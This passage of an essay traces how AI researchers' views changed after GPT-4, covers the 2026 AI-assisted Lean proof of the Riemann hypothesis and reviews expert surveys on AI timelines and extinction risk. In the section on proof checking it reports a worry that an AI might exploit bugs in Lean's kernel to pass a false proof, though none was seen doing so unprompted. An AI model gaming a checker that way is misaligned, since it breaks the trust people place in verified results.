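Hinton left Google in early May 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and he now thought they were very close to doing so. He had long assumed that the brain learned better than any computer model of it. But GPT-4 seemed to contain far more knowledge than any person has, with, by his estimate, about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so he suspected it had the better way of learning. Digital models can also run as thousands of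 identical copies that share whatever each one learns, which people cannot do.

The point about copies is the stronger of the two. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge does not show that it learns more from each page. Hinton also had to guess the model's size, because OpenAI kept it secret.

Bengio's change of mind began before GPT-4. Time described his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now expected it within 5 to 20 years. That August, in his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore how people might misuse his research, and had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing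 control of superhuman AI.

Neither of them had an obvious reason to want this conclusion, since it made their life's work look dangerous. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry. In his August essay, he asked how rational colleagues who shared his values could disagree with him so strongly.

### LeCun, Mitchell, Marcus and Bender

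LeCun was one of those colleagues. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He accepted that machines would one day be more intelligent than people, but thought current systems lacked important elements. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers would build AI to be docile.

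Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was more sceptical about the technology itself. She expected AI to remain below human level for a long time, and thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. When she changed some details of a business-school exam question, ChatGPT got it wrong, although the changes would not have fooled a person. (A reader who tried her version on GPT-4 reported that it answered correctly every time.)

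Marcus wrote that GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses were "qualitatively the same as before", since it still invented facts and could not plan complex tasks. He was worried nonetheless, because two companies were releasing powerful, unreliable systems and hiding how they worked. He argued that if the companies would not be open about these systems, "we must contemplate shutting these projects down". Like Marcus, Bender wanted regulation and denied that language models were on the way to general intelligence. Both rejected Bengio's view of the technology but, like him, wanted more control over the companies.

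### Two appeals

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists soon signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Bengio and Marcus signed it for different reasons. Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "stochastic parrot" co-authors publicly criticised the letter, saying it dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored the people whom AI companies were already harming.

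At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. As quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were first on the list of signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories, but LeCun did not sign.

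Both Bengio, who had asked for a pause, and Altman, whose company had not paused, could sign the statement because it did not say what anyone should do. Even so, it counts against Yudkowsky's forecast that heads of laboratories would keep writing against alarmism until very near the end. The organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously, which is also what Yudkowsky's fire alarm would do. After May 2023, a researcher who worried about extinction could point out that two Turing Award winners and the heads of the leading companies had signed the statement.

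### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Beforehand, 67% of the audience said yes and 33% said no, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds.

The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The video of the debate gives the result as 61% to 39%. A reader's comment on von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, records that the organisers later corrected this to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) accordingly lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, although nearly two-thirds of those who voted by email still saw an existential threat. Nobody knows how many people voted by email, so the swing may be due to who replied.

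Von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio, noticed that the winning pair disagreed. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and would be safe, while Mitchell thought it was not possible. A future model that was clearly more capable than people at most tasks would prove Mitchell wrong without refuting LeCun's argument.

### No consensus among the worried

The worried experts did not agree on everything either. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues circulated a first version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in 2023 and published the final one in *Science* in 2024. They called it a "consensus paper", but their abstract acknowledged "a lack of consensus" among researchers about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

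The 25 authors agree that large companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and that strict rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. They argue that such rules are politically feasible even while people disagree about timelines, because the rules would relax if progress slowed.

### Where they stand in 2026

In September 2026, during a new round of public alarm about extinction, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that Hinton put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton also said anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, also calls any such number a wild guess, but thinks catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". They agree that nobody can calculate the risk but still disagree about how much to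 worry.

LeCun predicted in the Munk Debate that language models would soon be obsolete, according to a reader of von Wendt's account. Three years later, the strongest AI systems are still built on them, though companies have added a great deal of other training and many tools.

Bengio has stayed worried. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer kinds of AI, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support. The report's 2026 edition concluded that current systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control, so his concern is about future systems.

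Marcus's argument has barely changed since GPT-4's release. In December 2025, he told an audience that language models were a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, which he thinks could bring the revolution that language models have failed to deliver (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). When an essay in Nature claimed that AGI had arrived, Marcus and two colleagues replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay confused high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

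Mitchell now asks for a different kind of evidence that an ability is emergent. In 2025 she and two co-authors argued that test scores can't show this, whether they rise smoothly or abruptly, and that researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. That year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book that treats most claims about AI's powers as marketing.

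### Agreement on the scores, division on the rest

Hardly anyone disputed the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-4, though some questioned how the bar exam essays were marked. Experts disagreed about what the scores measured, but both Bubeck and his critics thought exams were a poor guide to what a machine can do.

Experts disagreed most about how to reach general AI. GPT-4 and ChatGPT changed Hinton's and Bengio's views a lot but hardly changed those of LeCun, Mitchell, Marcus and Bender, so the six disagreed more than before.

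Many experts, including some who thought GPT-4 had little to do with AGI, wanted more openness and some regulation. They stopped agreeing when anyone proposed a specific measure, such as a pause. Experts also still disagreed about whether worry was justified, but it had become much easier to express in public, as we would expect from Grace's account.

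## The mathematical proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems repeatedly met the standard that Sébastien Bubeck had set in 2023, proving theorems that people could not. Computers could also check many of the proofs, so experts should have found it easier to agree about them than about GPT-4's exam results.

On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for a flowing liquid can break down. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe the argument that followed over how to divide the credit between people and the machine. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, compared the moment to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov.

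On 6 October OpenAI released more than 350 further results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no paper explaining the proof.

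### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no factors except one and themselves. Nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but primes become rarer at a predictable average rate. The Riemann hypothesis is that the primes never stray too far from this average, as the mathematician Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

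For example, the usual formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error at one million is at most about 550. It gives a similar limit for every larger number, including those too large for any computer to count up to. The limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

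Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which takes in a complex number (a point on a plane, with a "real" and an "imaginary" coordinate) and gives out another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, but these zeros matter little. The hypothesis says that every other zero has a real coordinate of exactly 1/2, so they all lie on one straight line. Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the further right the zero lies, the faster its ripple grows. If one lay to the right of the line, the estimate of that count would sometimes be much further off than the hypothesis allows.

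Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalised version, which covers primes within regular sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19.

### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof includes all the small steps that most published proofs leave for readers to fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

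Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel accepts "12 is even" as the next step because it follows by a rule of logic. It would reject "13 is even", and a single rejected step makes the whole proof fail. The check doesn't depend on why anyone took a step or where the argument is going, so 17 million lines take longer to check than 17 but require no more understanding.

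People therefore don't have to read every line, as long as they are sure that the theorem at the end is the right one and that the checking program works.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how the first of these can go wrong. Buzzard wrote two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his version is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

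The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that human experts have checked. Some theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra whose original proof is famously long. The Lean statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them.

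The checking program can also contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, and that people worried an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He had never seen an AI try this without being asked. Still, he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it works correctly. Mathematicians can also run several independently written checkers, since a false proof would have to get past all of them.

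### Agreement within a day

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof that AI writes in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem in ordinary language? | Yes. It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
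| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Yes. Two independent comparison programs confirmed the match |
| Could it depend on a bug in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers all accepted it, including con-leche |

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had done much of this on the first day. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without an error. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis as an assumption. A checker written independently of Lean accepted the proof in 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Alpöge's employer, but he published his files so that anyone could repeat the checks without it.

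Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check and also found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed six checkers.

The Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Yates notes that mathematicians checked the proof in about a day, though an important proof usually takes months to verify. It helped that specialists had agreed on how to judge a proof before they saw it, as they had with entries in the protein contest that AlphaFold won.

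On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that his colleague, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, had written without AI. Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned because of Alpöge's news. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, so it isn't a fair test of human proofs in general, but it does show that a readable proof may still be much harder to verify than an unreadable one.

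### Forecasts of 2035

Just before the announcement, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was for a proof in about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In July the forecast had been for the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters on the site rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better, answering 0.05% when someone asked it for the chance of such an effort succeeding within a 40-day window.

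Specialists had been cautious too. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had improved a bound on a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it did not expect the techniques used to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Both statements may well have been right about that result, since Alpöge's timeline for the eventual proof begins instead with a result that OpenAI published in October.

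By November, people who were following closely had more reason to expect a surprise, because AI had already proved that none of the important zeros lies more than 3/8 from the line. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts a dinner the night before the announcement, where someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The published forecast therefore overstates how much the proof surprised the best-informed people, much as the "ten more years" figure did for AlphaGo.

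Some people then changed their forecasts very quickly. Another Millennium problem, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the chance of someone settling it before 2028 rose on prediction markets from 5% to above 50% in a week. He thinks 5% was too low, but that the rise was an overreaction.

### The October papers

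OpenAI's October release led to much less agreement, partly because many of the papers had no Lean proof to check. Buzzard counts 722 papers, 290 of them with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

In about 38 cases, the Lean code doesn't include the paper's main theorem, so it can't confirm the main result. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but nobody had yet done all of them.

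Other complaints were about conduct as much as errors. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and to credit earlier ideas. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting both and of splitting 372 results into 719 documents. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, report that mathematicians' reactions ranged from excitement to frustration, but they consider it clear that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

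Critics also questioned the link between the Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The successful Lean check may therefore be no evidence that the written argument is correct, although the mismatch doesn't make the theorem false. The Riemann proof had no written argument, so this problem didn't arise.

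### Is an unreadable proof worth having?

The strongest critics of the Riemann proof were De Toffoli and Duede, who argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. A reader can in principle check every step of an ordinary proof without taking anybody's word for it. The ideas in it can also help with other problems. Formal proofs have long been the ideal of rigour, but De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written ones may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

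This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians usually value, but a poor reason to call the triumph empty. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All those conclusions now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. A reader who doesn't trust Alpöge can also run a checker, which is less satisfying than following the argument but doesn't rely entirely on his word.

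Hales, writing before the Riemann proof appeared, cared instead that mathematics is consistent and more reliable than anything else science depends on. Machine checking serves that aim very well. He and the two philosophers can agree on every fact about a Lean proof and still disagree about how valuable it is.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The first, about the Euler fluid equations, had a proof that people could read. The second, a further Navier–Stokes result, had a readable paper that still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, though he thought it would help that mathematicians could ask a human author about it.

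Tao had been more worried in September, a few days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao (2026) wrote that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He explained that engineers and weather forecasters already manage well without a solution, so most of the problem's value lies in what mathematicians learn by working on it. A solution that taught them nothing could do the field more harm than good.

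Buzzard and his co-authors were similarly torn about formal proofs. They liked the idea of putting all of mathematics into Lean but were deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They wrote that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Yates compared the news to waking up to find that a mountain outside his bedroom window had vanished. He also thought that producing proofs might stop being the hard part of a mathematician's job.

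Alpöge did not think the code was enough either. In his announcement, he said he expected others to simplify the argument massively. He joked that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted three days later that it was really about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Work on explaining the proof started immediately. By 22 November Rubinstein had used three AI models to help write a 265-page guide. The guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions stated in fairly traditional terms, but does not yet prove any of them. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's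 ideas will take years. If that work succeeds, most of De Toffoli and Duede's objection to this particular proof will no longer apply.

### How much did Alpöge contribute?

Gary Marcus, whose tests had shown GPT-3 treating grape juice as poisonous, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that many people wrongly thought AI had done it alone. An exceptionally talented mathematician had guided Claude for months, and Marcus believed that current AI could not have succeeded without him.

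By Alpöge's account, both of them played a large part. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on how many times over an expression equals zero at a point. This is closely related to differentiation in calculus, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge thought of a way to imitate part of Stepanov's method in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to apply it.

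Claude then suggested repeating an operation called a theta lift in a long chain, with each link imitating one more of the missing zeros. For primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Some evidence supports Marcus's view. When Anthropic staff asked Claude to prove the hypothesis earlier in the year, it failed and produced the related August result instead. But the comparison is weak, because months had passed and other useful mathematics had appeared by the time Alpöge succeeded. His timeline for the proof covers only six weeks.

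Marcus's point also applies less well to the year's other results. Torres cites a Quanta report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. So AI could already prove many open theorems with very little human help, even if the hardest one needed an expert to choose the direction.

### What it shows about AI in general

Marcus concluded that the proof did not mean AGI had arrived, since an AGI would not have needed Alpöge. He was right that the proof didn't settle the matter, because one proof can't show that a system does most intellectual work as well as people. But needing Alpöge doesn't quite rule out AGI, since human mathematicians need collaborators too, and no person had proved the hypothesis without Claude.

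He also wrote that the proof was hardly elegant at 250,000 pages, and that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics. The page count came from a joke by Alpöge. The second criticism was true when he made it on 22 November, but the code had been out for only two days.

In 2017 Yudkowsky predicted that people would explain away each impressive result by saying that the task had turned out to be easier than it looked. Few would say that about the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus instead pointed to the human's role and the inelegance of the result. New objections therefore replaced the old one, as Yudkowsky predicted in his broader argument, but that doesn't make them wrong.

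Yudkowsky was alarmed. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody could build a weapon from it yet, but the same process might soon produce uranium that would work.

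The argument depends on how many important tasks resemble proving a theorem. Lean can check an attempted proof quickly, with little computing power and almost perfect accuracy, so an AI can try a huge number of ideas and keep those that work. Some AI research is similar, because a researcher can measure whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate. But experiments on large models are expensive, and a higher score may not measure what the researcher cares about, as with GPT-4's exams. Alpöge also couldn't have used a checker to decide which approach was worth six weeks. Marcus and Yudkowsky could both accept the proof completely and still disagree about how far this kind of success will spread.

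Aaronson used his title to mock the claim that language models are only stochastic parrots, but some readers missed the irony and scolded him for using the phrase. The proof is hard to reconcile with a model that merely stitches together familiar text. It bears less directly on Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, which is about meaning. Lean checks only form, so someone who accepts their argument can say that language models should do best at formal proof.

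### Had people named it in advance?

Yudkowsky said that earlier results left room for reasonable doubt, because AI might have been solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thought the Riemann hypothesis was different because, for three decades, it had been the one mathematical result that people named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

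If so, this would be a big improvement on AlphaGo, where he described his warning sign only in private. But the statement Mowshowitz quotes does not identify anyone who named the hypothesis or give a date. It is also a recollection from after the event, and Yudkowsky had misremembered the forecast for AlphaGo's match.

The hypothesis had appeared in writing about AI risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to settle it and converts the Solar System into computing hardware to do so. But he was illustrating how a harmless goal can lead to disaster, not predicting that a proof would mean disaster was near. The Metaculus forecast is also only partial support, because it shows that people considered an eventual proof worth forecasting, but not that they considered it a sign of danger.

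An AI proof would count as a sign named in advance only if someone had said in a public, dated statement before 2026 what such a proof would imply about risk. Without that statement, a sceptic can accept the proof and deny having agreed that it would be a warning.

The clearest changes of mind after the 2026 proofs were about mathematics. Buzzard introduced *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a guest post on how AI now lets mathematicians check their own papers in Lean, by writing that in 2024 he probably wouldn't have believed 2026 would be like this. Yates expects people to remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Neither said he had become more worried about catastrophe. Yudkowsky, who says the proof was a sign named in advance, was already among the people most worried about AI, and the proof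 gave him another reason to worry. Marcus did not treat it as a sign of AGI and still held that AGI had yet to arrive.

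## What repeated surveys and forecasting panels show

Most of the reactions to the five jumps came from prominent people, many of whom had taken a public position years earlier. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of less famous researchers. A survey that repeats its questions can show whether the typical forecast changed after a jump and whether the answers moved closer together.

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace works. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) set the main question, which is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimate when this will be feasible, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. A smaller group of respondents estimates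 when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents also divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The later results come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
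|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | May–June, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | June–August, two years after GPT-3 and four months before ChatGPT | October, seven months after GPT-4 |
| Respondents | Authors at two conferences | Authors at the same two | Authors at six venues |
| Responses (rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Even odds of AI doing every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds of AI doing every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
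| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, average | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Each respondent gives three estimates, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. The researchers fit a curve to each person's estimates and average all the curves. The date they report is the year in which the average reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

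Averaging experts' forecasts does not distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. If two researchers estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2050, their average is 50% whether both say 50% or one says 10% and the other says 90%.

### One year, then thirteen

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to do every task moved by one year. Those six years included AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. The small change suggests that, on balance, progress looked about as fast as researchers had expected. Over the next 14 months, the date moved 13 years closer.

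Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier.

The October 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would routinely prove publishable theorems within 22 years, and a 50% chance that it would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27. The forecast for publishable theorems had hardly changed since 2022. By 2026, AI systems were solving long-standing problems.

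AlphaGo's effect is hard to measure because nobody asked quite the same question beforehand. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to their survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, when AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers. The closest comparable figure in the 2016 survey was 2057, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Forecasts were later after AlphaGo than before it, but the 2016 definition was also stricter, since it required AI to beat people at every task.

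One study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), did follow the same people, resurveying some of the 2016 respondents in late 2019, before GPT-3. Their combined forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. These results show no sign that AlphaGo Zero had made them expect human-level AI sooner.

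### The spread stayed wide

Some respondents in 2016 were almost certain that AI would do every task by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100, according to the blog Slate Star Codex. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap is more than three times the 13-year shift that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. Seniority and citation count made no clear difference to the forecasts.

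The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, so the margin of error around its average forecast is narrower. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, however much the respondents disagree. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn against reading the narrower margin as a sign that researchers were coming to agree.

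The best direct comparison of spread comes from a question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Width of the middle half of answers | 19 points | 19 points |

Only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the survey could have missed a modest change, though probably not a move to consensus. Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed between these two surveys, but the typical researcher's estimate did not change.

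Researchers even seemed to grow less worried on the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, as the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero.

Opinions on what would follow human-level AI were also stable. In all three surveys, the median respondent saw about an even chance that AI doing its own research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The many developments in AI between 2016 and 2023 apparently gave researchers little reason to change this estimate.

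### What researchers wanted done

Researchers came closest to agreeing about safety research. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, then to 70% in 2023. Almost all of the rise came before ChatGPT's release. Higher priority was also easy to support, because the question did not mention any trade-offs.

Researchers were split on how fast AI should advance. In a 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. In another survey of researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 40% said people should not develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said they should.

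By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This may reflect a real change since 2023, but the three surveys asked different people different questions, so the percentages do not form a trend.

### How much depends on the wording

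In 2016, survey respondents forecast that AI would be able to do every task in 45 years and every occupation in 122. The two forecasts should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. Yet in 2023 they were still 69 years apart, about five times as far as the task forecast had moved since 2022.

Nobody knows why the gap is so large. People who got the occupations question had first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. They also were not told to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

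A smaller change of wording also affects the answers. Half the respondents are asked for the year by which they see a 50% chance of the milestone, and the other half for its probability by a particular year. Logically, these are two ways of describing the same belief. In 2023, respondents who named a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while the probabilities given by the other half implied 34 years.

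The forecasts from these two wordings differ by more than the 13-year shift, but the wording cannot explain that shift because AI Impacts used both wordings each time. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast.

Slate Star Codex concluded from the 2016 results that "everything they say contradicts each other and quite often themselves". This slightly overstates the case, since different people answered the different versions of the question, and no individual was shown to contradict themselves. Still, if most researchers had settled views, similar groups of them should not differ by 77 years on nearly the same question. Some of the apparent disagreement between experts probably comes from guessing.

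The low response rates seem less serious. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person AI Impacts contacted, and researchers in industry were 61% as likely. But forecasts varied little with either characteristic. AI Impacts also kept its invitations vague, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not be especially likely to respond.

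### Disagreeing without knowing it

The 2016 survey also asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive. More than half said "not much". In 2023, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

Some of them were right, because a researcher near the middle of a very wide range disagrees little with the typical researcher, even if many colleagues' forecasts are decades earlier or later. But AI Impacts took the 2016 answers as a sign that researchers did not realise how much their forecasts varied, which is plausible because few of them discussed the subject formally.

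Pluralistic ignorance would hide agreement among worried researchers, but these answers suggest that researchers also imagined agreement that did not exist. (The language researchers surveyed in 2022 made a different mistake and overestimated how many colleagues believed in scale.) A researcher who changes their forecast after a jump and assumes that colleagues think alike could easily conclude that the whole field has changed its view.

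### What moved the forecasts in 2023?

The 13-year shift is hard to attribute to ChatGPT and GPT-4 alone. They are the obvious explanation, since the forecast had barely changed in the previous six years, but in the same 14 months two open letters drew wide publicity, Hinton left Google, and several countries began to discuss regulation seriously for the first time. Every AI researcher lived through these events, so there is no comparison group that saw the new models but missed the publicity.

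The respondents had changed as well. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, a LessWrong post, notes that an average can move entirely because different people are forecasting. Grace and colleagues ruled out the possibility that adding more conferences caused the shift, because in 2023 authors from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. But half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, so many could not have taken part in 2016.

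The lack of change in forecasts before 2022 is just as hard to interpret, because surveys six years apart cannot show whether GPT-3 had no effect or brought forecasts forward after some disappointment had pushed them back.

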